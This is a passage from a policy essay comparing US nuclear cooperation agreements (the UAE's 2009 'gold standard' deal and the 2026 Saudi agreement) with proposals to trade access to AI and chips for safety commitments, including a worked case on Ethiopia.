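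The problem is small for most countries that receive AI as aid, just as few recipients of IAEA farming projects could have built a bomb. A donor could therefore check projects individually, as the agency does, provided that it judged them by the capability they add. The Iranian cable project showed that a project's label is a poor guide to this. A request for "AI in health" might include a cluster large enough to train advanced models.

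The Gulf states are a harder case because they are buying enough chips to develop powerful systems of their own. The publicly known conditions on those chips are mostly meant to prevent diversion to China, and few cover how a Gulf government itself may use the chips. The central promise in the nuclear bargain, by contrast, is about the recipient's own conduct.

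## The UAE's 2009 nuclear agreement and the Saudi agreement of 2026

Power reactors are a much bigger reward than the IAEA's aid projects. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory in exchange for access to American nuclear technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require this promise. American officials hoped that other countries would make it too, but the agreement that the United States signed with Saudi Arabia, the UAE's neighbour, in July 2026 does not include it.

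### Why making fuel is more dangerous than using it

A country can run power reactors for decades on fuel it buys abroad. If it makes its own fuel, it also has most of what it needs to make a bomb. Natural uranium contains about 139 heavier atoms for every atom of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment removes the heavier atoms. When uranium-235 atoms make up 5 per cent of the total, the usual upper limit for reactor fuel, 19 heavier atoms remain for each one, and at 20 per cent only 4 remain. Reaching 5 per cent therefore takes about two thirds of the work needed to make weapons-grade uranium, and reaching 20 per cent takes about nine tenths.

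Fuelling one large reactor for a year also takes far more enrichment than making material for a bomb, roughly 120,000 units of enrichment work compared with about 5,000. A plant that can fuel a single reactor could therefore make material for more than 20 bombs a year if its owner reconfigured it. Reprocessing spent fuel yields plutonium, which can also be used in bombs.

### What the law requires

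Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires the United States to have an agreement with a foreign government before American companies can sell that country reactors, fuel or major components. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, lists nine conditions that such an agreement must contain. The partner must accept IAEA safeguards on its whole nuclear programme. Most of the other conditions apply only to American goods and what the partner makes with them. The partner must protect these from theft, keep them out of any military use, and get American consent before transferring, enriching or reprocessing them. If the partner tests a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand the goods back.

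Under these conditions, a partner can still enrich its own uranium in a plant of its own design without American consent. The "gold standard" closes this gap by requiring the partner to give up all enrichment and reprocessing at home, wherever the material comes from. Members of Congress who use the term often also mean that the partner must accept an additional protocol. Nuclear Engineering International's *US greenlights Saudi nuclear deal* notes that the gold standard is a policy preference, not a requirement of section 123.

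Congress has 90 days to review an ordinary agreement, not counting long recesses. The agreement then takes effect unless both chambers have passed a resolution against it, which the president can veto. The president may exempt an agreement from one of the nine conditions, but Congress must then vote to approve the agreement.

### What the UAE gave up

Article 7 of the agreement, published in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), bars the UAE from having enrichment or reprocessing plants and from any related activity on its territory. President Obama told Congress that no American nuclear partner had accepted such an obligation before. The UAE also had to bring an additional protocol into force before the United States would license any exports, which was another first.

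If the UAE breaks Article 7, the United States may stop cooperating, take back what it supplied and end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The United States must pay fair market value for anything it takes back, and it should normally let the UAE correct an accidental breach. The agreement runs for 30 years, but the Article 7 ban lasts as long as American nuclear items remain in the country.

The text calls the UAE's decision voluntary and says the agreement does not affect either country's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. This wording probably made the promise easier to sign, since many governments regard enrichment as a right under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

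### What it received, and why it agreed

The UAE wanted reactors to generate electricity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*, its officials expected to need 40 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2020, up from about 16, and did not think they could get enough natural gas to supply it. A country with a few reactors saves no money by building its own enrichment plant, so the UAE gave up little by promising not to enrich uranium.

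The promise also earned the UAE trust, which it badly needed. Until 2004, the country had been a vital transit point for Pakistan's purchases of parts for nuclear weapons, according to the Washington Institute (2009). Members of Congress also worried about sensitive goods reaching Iran through Emirati ports, and some wanted the UAE to tighten its export controls before the nuclear agreement took effect. By giving up enrichment, the UAE could distinguish itself from Iran. On the day of the signing, its embassy already called its approach a "gold standard" in *President Obama advances US-UAE Bilateral Nuclear Energy Agreement* (2009).

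American companies gained less than officials had hoped. In July 2009 Ellen Tauscher, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told Congress that Washington expected the UAE to give American industry "strong consideration", according to testimony published by the Acronym Institute. Around the end of that year the UAE chose the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) to build four reactors at Barakah. South Korea's export bank agreed to lend $10 billion.

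The American agreement still mattered to the Korean project because KEPCO's reactor is based on an American design and uses American components, which needed American export approval. The US Export-Import Bank lent $2 billion in 2012 to pay for American equipment and services at the site. All four reactors were in commercial operation by September 2024 and can supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

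### How much the agreement added

The UAE had decided against enrichment before it signed the 2009 agreement. It published a nuclear policy in spring 2008 that ruled out enrichment and reprocessing, and repeated this in a non-binding memorandum with the United States that April. In October 2009, before the agreement took effect, it banned both by law. Tauscher told Congress that the agreement "recognizes" commitments the UAE had already made. If additionality means a change in the UAE's plans, the agreement seems to have had almost none.

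But the UAE may have adopted its policy because it wanted the agreement. The policy paper and the memorandum came out within weeks of each other, and any government that wanted American reactor technology in 2008 knew what Washington would ask for. If so, the prospect of the deal changed the UAE's behaviour before the deal existed, as the prospect of American chips later led G42 to drop Huawei.

The agreement also made the decision harder to reverse than a policy paper alone would have. Saudi Arabia signed a similar memorandum with the United States in May 2008 and said then that it would rely on the international market for fuel, but it never made this a binding promise. By 2019 its energy minister was saying that the kingdom wanted "the full cycle", including enrichment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*.

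The comparison doesn't prove that the treaty is why the UAE kept its promise, since a government willing to bind itself is probably also less likely to change its mind, and Saudi leaders may feel more threatened by Iran. But it does show that a statement of intent is worth little when circumstances change. In the earlier inequality, C was close to zero for the UAE in 2009, when Washington obtained its binding promise. C could rise later if the UAE's neighbours began to enrich, and the promise would be most valuable then.

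### The clause on equal terms

The UAE worried that a neighbour might later get a better deal. In a minute attached to the agreement, the United States therefore confirmed that the terms it gave the UAE would be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those it gave any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If Washington signs a more generous agreement in the region, the UAE can ask for talks on amending its own.

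The Congressional Research Service interprets this clause as a right to consultation about "the possibility of amending" the agreement. The United States must consult the UAE, but the UAE's terms do not change automatically. The clause also covers only the Middle East, so the UAE could not invoke it when the United States relaxed its policy towards South Korea.

Officials had meant the clause to push standards up. Egypt's 1981 agreement with the United States contained a similar clause, so the UAE's terms had to be at least as strict as Egypt's. The UAE accepted stricter terms, and its own clause made those the minimum for the next country in the region. This works only as long as the United States refuses to go below the minimum. Once it accepts weaker terms from another country in the region, the same clause gives the UAE a reason to ask for weaker terms too.

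### Who followed the UAE

Only two of the 26 American nuclear agreements in force, those with the UAE and Taiwan, meet the gold standard (Menton, 2026, *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*). Taiwan had already yielded to American pressure over its nuclear programme in the 1970s, and it closed its last reactor in May 2025.

Other governments refused or got softer terms:

| Partner | Outcome | Likely reason |
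|---|---|---|
| Jordan | No agreement; it picked a Russian supplier in 2013, then dropped the project over its cost | It had uranium deposits and did not want to sign away a treaty right |
| Vietnam | A 2014 agreement that mentions its intention to buy fuel abroad, without a binding ban | It had already chosen Russian and Japanese suppliers |
| South Korea | A 2015 agreement that allows enrichment below 20 per cent if a joint commission approves | It has a large nuclear industry and wanted treatment closer to Japan's |

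Japan already had advance American consent to reprocess spent fuel. The United States blocked South Korea from pursuing enrichment until November 2025, when President Trump dropped American opposition. The two governments are now negotiating the scope of a Korean programme, which will not use American enrichment technology.

Critics of the gold standard argue that it loses the United States sales without preventing enrichment, because buyers can go to Russia, China, France or South Korea. Egypt's experience supports their argument, since Russia is building four reactors there and financing most of the cost, even though Egypt has not accepted an additional protocol. A country that wants only reactors therefore has good alternatives to American suppliers, although the United States has some control over Korean exports because Korean reactors use American technology.

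The argument is much weaker for enrichment technology. Menton notes that neither Russia nor China has shown much interest in supplying it to customers. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, prefers to sell fuel for the whole life of its reactors, which it could not do if customers made their own. Since 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes the United States, Russia and China, has also asked its members not to sell enrichment technology to a country without an additional protocol or an equivalent regional arrangement. The guideline is not binding, but Russia and China have not supplied Saudi Arabia with this technology. A supplier can therefore face stiff competition to sell a country reactors but almost none to sell it enrichment technology.

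### The Saudi agreement

Saudi Arabia plans two large reactors near its borders with Qatar and the UAE, and has considered Chinese, French, Korean and Russian bids. Negotiations with the United States had dragged on since 2008 because the kingdom rejected US demands that it give up enrichment and accept an additional protocol. The Trump administration dropped both demands. The two energy ministers signed the agreement on 20 and 22 July 2026, and the administration sent it to Congress on 24 August.

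| | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment at home | Banned | Possible after a joint study and a written agreement |
| Additional protocol | Required before any American export licence | Not required |
| Extra inspections | Across the country | Only at sites that the cooperation covers |
| Choice of supplier | Free | Saudi Arabia agrees to work with "qualified suppliers" |

The enrichment terms start with a two-year joint study of whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes commercial sense. If the governments then agree in writing, a plant could enrich uranium to 5 per cent. After a further study, the limit could rise to 20 per cent. Press reports describe a "black box" plant, which Americans would build and run without letting Saudi staff near the centrifuges. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons.

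Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia could enrich alone or with another country after ten years if the study came out against an American plant. If so, the study affects whether Americans will be involved more than whether the kingdom will ever enrich. The public text does not settle this, but the Arms Control Association thinks that two confidential letters accompanying the agreement may cover the ten-year period.

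Instead of the additional protocol, the countries signed a bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out. Inspectors could visit covered sites with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already there, and take environmental samples. But the arrangement doesn't appear to let them visit undeclared sites. This is a serious omission, because the additional protocol exists mainly to help inspectors find secret facilities. The administration's assessment mentions reports of an undeclared nuclear site near al Uyaynah, on which Saudi Arabia declined to comment. The IAEA can request a special inspection under ordinary safeguards, but has rarely done so.

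### The defence and the objections

Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the agreements uphold "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation", according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). That is not true by the usual measure, since the agreement lacks the additional protocol. Wright apparently also claimed that only two American partners had adopted such a protocol. Menton corrects this, noting that only Argentina and Brazil have not, and that they inspect each other under a regional system.

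The administration has better arguments. The gold standard was never the norm, and Saudi Arabia had refused it for years. Washington will know more about the Saudi programme if the kingdom buys American reactors rather than Chinese ones. The study also postpones any decision on enrichment, and Wright has said there is no reason to bring enrichment to Saudi Arabia in the near term. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, described the bilateral safeguards as very stringent.

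Critics cite a 2018 remark by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman that Saudi Arabia would get a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did. They doubt that a black box would stay closed for decades, because Saudi regulators would need information about the plant and a future Saudi government could seize it. Senator John Barrasso, a Republican, warned that the deal could make it harder to persuade Iran to give up enrichment. Representative Brad Sherman, a Democrat, wanted the same safeguards as in the UAE agreement, according to WNYC's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia*.

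*Saudi Arabia's Gilded Nuclear Sweetheart Deal* (Arms Control Today, 2026) argued before the signing that the United States had in effect traded sensitive technology for exclusivity. In return for a path to enrichment, Saudi Arabia had promised to treat American companies as its preferred partners, a promise the article considered unenforceable. The final text is firmer, but the list of qualified suppliers can include foreign companies if both governments agree. The United States made a similar bet with India. Officials promised reactor sales when they negotiated that agreement, but no American company has sold India a reactor since it was concluded in 2008.

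The day after announcing the deal, Trump wrote that it was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. The text contains no such condition. Earlier administrations had also wanted this exchange, and Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement* reports that Saudi Arabia made nuclear cooperation one of its conditions for normal relations with Israel. But Trump made the demand after both ministers had signed, and sent the text to Congress unchanged. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) predicted that Saudi Arabia would wait for the review period to end.

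House Democrats introduced a resolution to block the agreement in September (Zengerle, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026). The resolution would need enough votes to override a veto. On 3 December, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicted that the agreement would take effect later that month. White House officials still insisted that cooperation would depend on the Abraham Accords. Democrats won both chambers in November, and the new Congress could attach conditions to exports, as an earlier Congress did for China. Those conditions would also have to survive a veto.

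### What this does to the UAE's bargain

Once the Saudi agreement is in force, the UAE will have a good case for reopening its own. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* asks whether the Emiratis will seek similarly relaxed terms. They do not appear to have done so publicly yet.

The UAE has some reasons not to ask for equal terms. It buys its fuel on the world market, and it would have to change its law to enrich at home. Enriching would also damage the reputation for restraint that has helped it in Washington, most recently over chips. The United States could reply that equal terms include equal obligations, and ask the UAE to commit to using qualified suppliers. The UAE also can't easily judge how the two agreements compare while the letters are secret.

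But in 2015, after that year's nuclear deal allowed Iran to keep enriching uranium, Representative Ed Royce said the Emirati ambassador had told him the UAE no longer felt bound by its promise not to enrich. The UAE's embassy said its official position had not changed. The equal-terms clause did not apply then because Iran had no nuclear agreement with the United States, but it would apply to the Saudi agreement.

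Even if the UAE never asks, the Saudi agreement weakens enforcement of the UAE's promise. If the UAE broke Article 7 in 2035, the United States would have to punish one ally for an activity it might be helping a neighbouring ally carry out. In the earlier inequality, p therefore falls even though the text of the UAE's agreement is unchanged.

### Lessons for AI deals

The UAE had no enrichment programme and little reason to want one, so its acceptance of the 2009 terms was weak evidence of what Saudi Arabia or South Korea would accept. Similarly, a country without large data centres might readily agree to check who rents its computing power, but its agreement would not show that other countries would do the same. A donor should still ask such a country early, because a binding promise could matter a lot if the country later builds a cloud industry.

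A concession to a new buyer can also undo an earlier buyer's commitment. Suppose a supplier values each buyer's safety promise at 30. A new buyer refuses to make the promise, and a deal without it is worth 50 to the supplier after allowing for the extra risk. If one earlier buyer has an equal-terms clause and uses it to drop its promise, the supplier's gain shrinks to 20. With two such buyers, the supplier loses 10. Such clauses should make a supplier less willing to make concessions, but only if the supplier considers them when negotiating with new buyers. American officials sought commercial gains from the Saudi deal and seem to have given the UAE's clause little weight.

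Washington relaxed rules meant to prevent harm and obtained a preference for its own suppliers. A government selling AI packages could make the same trade by dropping a requirement to test public systems if the buyer agrees to exclude Chinese companies. That trade would be especially hard to justify if no rival was offering the dangerous item, as was the case with enrichment. Competition over ordinary cloud services, for example, is a poor reason to relax conditions on the most capable models.

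Whether a condition survived also seems to have depended on its legal force. The Saudi agreement kept the nine conditions in section 123, none of which the president could have left out without a vote of Congress. In December 2019 Congress passed a rule on additional protocols, but a president could avoid it by sending Congress a report, which the administration did in November 2025. The gold standard had no legal force, and the administration abandoned it. Most American conditions on chips are in licences and private agreements that officials can change without a vote, so they are closer to the gold standard than to section 123.

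Concessions may spread faster with AI hardware than with reactors. A nuclear agreement lasts 30 years, and the UAE needs a special clause to reopen its terms before then. AI chip buyers need new chips every few years and can bargain again each time. If one Gulf state got chips with lighter checks, its neighbours could ask for the same at their next purchase.

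## Proposals to trade AI access for safety commitments

Most AI deals that governments have made so far protect chips or favour the seller's companies. Since 2023, researchers at universities and think tanks have proposed instead that countries get access to AI if they agree to limit its dangers. The proposals differ in what a country would receive, what it would promise and who would check whether it kept its promises.

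### The first proposals

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, was an early paper to discuss trading AI access for safety commitments. Among other institutions, it considered a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it to people whom the market serves badly. One of the models was Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poorer countries. More speculatively, the paper suggested offering membership as a reward to countries that agreed to regulate AI more strictly or restrict its military use. A separate governance organisation could check compliance, by methods ranging from reading countries' own reports to inspecting large data centres.

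Ho and colleagues worried that their proposed Collaborative would have to give members powerful technology to be worth joining, and that some members might misuse or leak it. They also questioned whether the Collaborative would help poor countries more than other kinds of aid would, because these countries often lack the skills, infrastructure and local firms needed to use AI.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a more ambitious treaty to set up one international project that would build advanced AI and share the benefits among its members. In a version that Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) describe in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, only the consortium could train models with more than a set amount of computing power. A country with no AI laboratory would give up almost nothing by accepting that limit, so its signature would change little.

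### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed using trade restrictions as the incentive instead of gifts. An International AI Organization would certify whether a country's regulation of civilian AI met minimum standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods with AI in their supply chains from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them.

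A country that punishes a rule-breaker normally loses some trade, so each hopes that others will do it. Trager and colleagues would make enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified one could lose its own certificate. Countries could then avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together. The proposal raises p, the chance that a breach brings a penalty, in the earlier inequality p × B > C.

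The new organisation would review governments, and national regulators would oversee companies. If a government lacked the staff, the organisation could monitor companies on its behalf, so Trager and colleagues expect that poorer countries could join cheaply. Precedents include the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Ho and colleagues note that many countries that are not full members follow those rules because they think doing so is in their interest.

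Read literally, the import ban might cover even a shirt from a factory that uses AI to plan its cutting. An uncertified country that exports clothing could then lose far more from the ban than from losing its European tariff preferences, and factory workers would suffer for their government's failure.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives an idea of what grading countries would involve. It sorts jurisdictions into five tiers on subjects such as rules for AI agents. The top tier for agents requires rules on permissions, oversight and traceability, as well as regulatory action. The grades on cross-border cooperation come from public searches, which find published rules more easily than everyday enforcement. One indicator is whether the country's accreditation body has joined an international recognition arrangement, which it may have done to certify medical or food laboratories.

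### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, combined gifts and trade controls in one package for the United States, its allies and most other countries willing to accept the terms. O'Keefe had previously worked at OpenAI. Members would make three commitments:

- to regulate the most advanced AI within their borders, so that it did not create a risk of global catastrophe
- to share the benefits of safe AI, especially with members in the Global South
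- to keep dangerous AI from non-members, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing

The countries that gain most from AI would pay for the sharing. Recipients could choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe describes this as compensation for the burden of regulation, and wants recipients to help design the package from the start.

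An international organisation would set the standards and each government would write them into its own law. O'Keefe lists three ways to catch a government that failed to do so: inspections by the organisation's experts, reviews by other members, and intelligence and law enforcement work by powerful members such as the United States. The final penalty would be expulsion and the loss of advanced chips and models.

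O'Keefe recognises that a country could accept chips and model parameters, then leave the agreement and keep them. Hosted access would reduce this risk because the supplier can switch it off.

### Proposals since 2025

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough survey of what donors could share: resources for developing AI, such as computing power and data; access to finished systems; and money from AI profits or taxes. Donors could make any of these conditional on joining a safety agreement. The paper does not settle on one agreement or inspector. It recommends that donors start with low-risk help, such as internet infrastructure and narrow applications for health or farming, while governments discuss larger bargains.

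They also give reasons to doubt that rich countries would keep their promises. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries met the UN target of spending 0.7 per cent of national income on aid. A poor country that accepted lasting duties in exchange for a share of future AI profits would be relying on the same governments to pay.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a country unless it already met the safeguards of a new international AI agency. They would also track their own chips. The agreement would be demanding for supplier countries, which would have to let the agency's findings limit their sales. Nuclear suppliers exempted India from a comparable rule in 2008.

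Scholefield and colleagues recommend a "conditional AI safety treaty" under which government safety institutes would audit any model trained with more than a set amount of computing, and states would have to pause a model's development if the institutes found the risk unacceptable. "Conditional" refers to this pause, not to aid. They consider benefit-sharing and trade the most promising incentives for joining, but none of the provisions they list includes either.

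Two papers from 2026 also favour wider access. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access to AI models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* calls for controlled flows of computing power, algorithms and data to developing countries, and cites the technology-transfer provisions of the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. That agreement already requires rich members to encourage their companies to transfer technology to the least developed countries, which have long complained that they receive little.

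Governments have adopted parts of these ideas. The chip licences for the Gulf states grant access in exchange for commitments, although the published terms mostly concern security. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) urged Washington to use chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states", mainly out of concern for smuggling and American market share. In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million for AI capacity building and wider access in developing countries, and China's initiatives also promise shared benefits. Neither offer appears to depend on a recipient's safety record.

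### Ethiopia under Chips for Peace

Ethiopia would be a hard test for O'Keefe's proposal. It is a low-income country with no frontier AI developer, and it has signed the agreement founding China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

The offer would be worth something to Ethiopians. Dennis and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that moderate use of a leading model through its API cost about $18 a month, or 17 per cent of Ethiopia's monthly GDP per person. Prices have been falling quickly, but few nurses or teachers there could afford that. At $20 a month, the usual price then, subscriptions for 10,000 public employees would cost a donor $2.4 million a year, or $12 million over five years. Training and adaptation to Amharic and Oromo would cost extra.

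In return, members would mainly promise to regulate frontier AI, which would have almost no effect in a country that develops none. O'Keefe would also let each member set its own policy on models without dangerous capabilities, so the agreement would not cover a chatbot that gives crop advice. A donor that wants to reduce risk would have to ask for other commitments.

| Promise | Worth to the donor now | What would make it worth more | How the donor could check |
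|---|---|---|---|
| Stop chip diversion | Very little, because few advanced chips go there | Smugglers using Addis Ababa's large air-cargo hub | Customs and airline records |
| Refuse to host barred developers | Little | Foreign data centres coming for cheap hydropower | Electricity contracts and site visits |
| Report AI incidents | Some, because developers abroad may miss failures in Amharic | More ministries using AI | Published reports, compared with complaints and news |
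| Vote for a safety treaty | One vote among 193 UN members | A close vote | The public record |

A promise about hosting could be the most valuable. Chinese bitcoin miners have already moved to Ethiopia for its electricity, and AI developers who cannot get chips at home could follow them. The American rule on remote access applies from about 760 Nvidia H100s. Those chips would draw roughly one megawatt, much less than a large bitcoin mine, so an inspector checking only electricity bills could miss them.

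A rough calculation shows what a donor might pay. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a barred developer would otherwise build a large data centre in Ethiopia within ten years, and the donor would pay $200 million to prevent it. If Ethiopia's promise has a 50 per cent chance of holding when a developer arrives, the promise is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × $200 million = $5 million, less than half the cost of the subscriptions. In a country with better power and internet connections, where the chance of construction might be 20 per cent, the same promise would be worth $20 million. These numbers are guesses, but if they are roughly right, risk reduction alone would rarely justify a generous package for a country like Ethiopia, and the donor would need other reasons, such as development or future sales.

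The promise not to host certain developers would also cost Ethiopia the most, since it would lose foreign customers for its electricity. The loss would depend on which developers were barred. A ban on any developer that failed a published safety standard would leave Ethiopia free to work with most Chinese companies, but a ban on all Chinese companies would force it to choose between its two main suppliers of technology.

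Incident reporting is cheaper, and Ethiopians would benefit from it. A hospital might report that a model confused two drug names in Amharic, and the developer could correct the error for everyone. The donor should pay for staff to receive the reports.

A promise to vote a certain way is the easiest to keep and the least connected to safety. Donors pay for votes. Kuziemko and Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rises by 59 per cent while it holds a rotating seat on the UN Security Council. But a government can vote for a treaty without ratifying it, or ratify it without applying it, as many GSP+ countries have done with human rights conventions.

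### How much leverage donors have

Access to models gives a donor little leverage, because free alternatives are close behind. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, compared with about a year in its 2024 study. Open-weight models were still only months behind in late 2026. If a ministry values a leading closed model at 100 and the best free one at 85, it will accept a commitment whose burden it rates at 15 or less. It would agree to incident reporting but probably not to a ban on profitable data-centre customers.

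The gap matters more for a few uses. Dennis and colleagues suggest sharing AI that helps countries defend their networks, which would also protect the donor from attacks that spread across borders. A ministry under attack may highly value a model that finds software flaws a few months before the attackers' models do. Running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware, so a donor's hosting and engineering support may be harder to replace than the model.

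Chips give more leverage. According to O'Keefe, in 2024 the United States and its allies contributed more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Qatar accepted American monitoring in November 2026, which suggests that buyers still had no comparable alternative.

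But Ethiopia's nurses don't need a cluster of the newest chips, so this leverage works mainly on richer countries. CNAS (2025) recommended that Washington promote useful applications to reduce foreign demand for frontier computing power. If a country chose such applications over a national supercomputer, inspectors would have one less site to monitor, and the donor would reduce a risk without requiring a safety commitment.

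Another weakness of these proposals is that compliance is hard to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers mechanisms built into chips for several purposes, including a treaty with its own inspectors, who would need stronger guarantees than a national regulator. Mechanisms that meet this higher standard do not exist yet, and until they do, promises about what the chips compute will depend largely on trust.

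### Objections and replies

Sharing AI could spread the capabilities that the commitments are meant to contain, much as nuclear technical cooperation may have helped some weapons programmes. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing technology with a country that is behind in AI may encourage it to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. But they argue that donors can reduce these risks by controlling the form of access. Suppliers can host the model, block dangerous requests, and classify the jobs that customers run on shared computers. Donors can also provide narrow tools, or models a generation or two behind the newest.

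These measures address most of the objection when the aid is subscriptions for civil servants, which add little to what they could already download. They are much less reassuring when a country receives thousands of chips, or the parameters of a model more capable than any free one, because a donor can't withdraw the chips or the parameters by closing an account.

Critics also argue that conditions would entrench inequality. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025), Wiaterek and Snoeij stress that rivalry between the United States and China shapes how the benefits of AI reach other countries. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to lift the restriction in return for concessions. Under the American chip rule of November 2026, Indonesia and four other countries need licences that they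 did not need before, which gives officials something to offer. Safety rules written by donors would also face the ownership objection that borrowers raised against World Bank conditions.

O'Keefe proposes giving recipients a large part in designing the bargain, and Trager and colleagues propose giving countries without frontier AI seats on the new organisation's board. Both measures would give recipients some protection, but neither would stop a supplier from cutting off access over an unrelated dispute. Putting several years' money in an independent fund before the recipient takes on its duties would protect it better.

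There is also a case for sharing AI without conditions. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) mentions the argument that everyone bears some of the risk from AI and should therefore share the benefits. It contrasts this with deals such as the Nagoya Protocol, under which countries can claim a share of the benefits when others use their genetic resources. By the first argument, Ethiopia is owed something for a danger that others created, and asking it for concessions in return is unfair. A donor could accept this and still attach conditions to forms of help that create new risks, such as large numbers of chips.

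The most serious objection is that most of the risk lies outside poor countries. Scholefield and colleagues say that their treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the problem those two would face as an agreement between a leading country and a follower to pause frontier development. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the sooner a country that secretly resumed work would pass the frozen frontier, and the less time the other would have to respond. In Gan's example, the pause can hold for 18.9 months. Joint safety research that both sides can verify extends that to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it further, to 31.8 months.

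No amount of aid to Ethiopia would change those figures much. A donor whose only aim was to prevent a catastrophe should spend first on monitoring the leading developers. If it also wanted to pay other countries, it should choose those with cheap electricity, large data centres or chip-trading companies.

Supporters of wider deals reply that if the leading countries agreed to limits, their developers would have reason to move computing power elsewhere, and a country that is unimportant today could matter a great deal. A promise signed early, like the UAE's on uranium enrichment, would then be useful. This is a good argument for asking countries like Ethiopia for a promise about large data centres, but a poor one for making nurses' access to a medical chatbot depend on that promise, because if the country broke it, the donor would have to either ignore the breach or punish patients.
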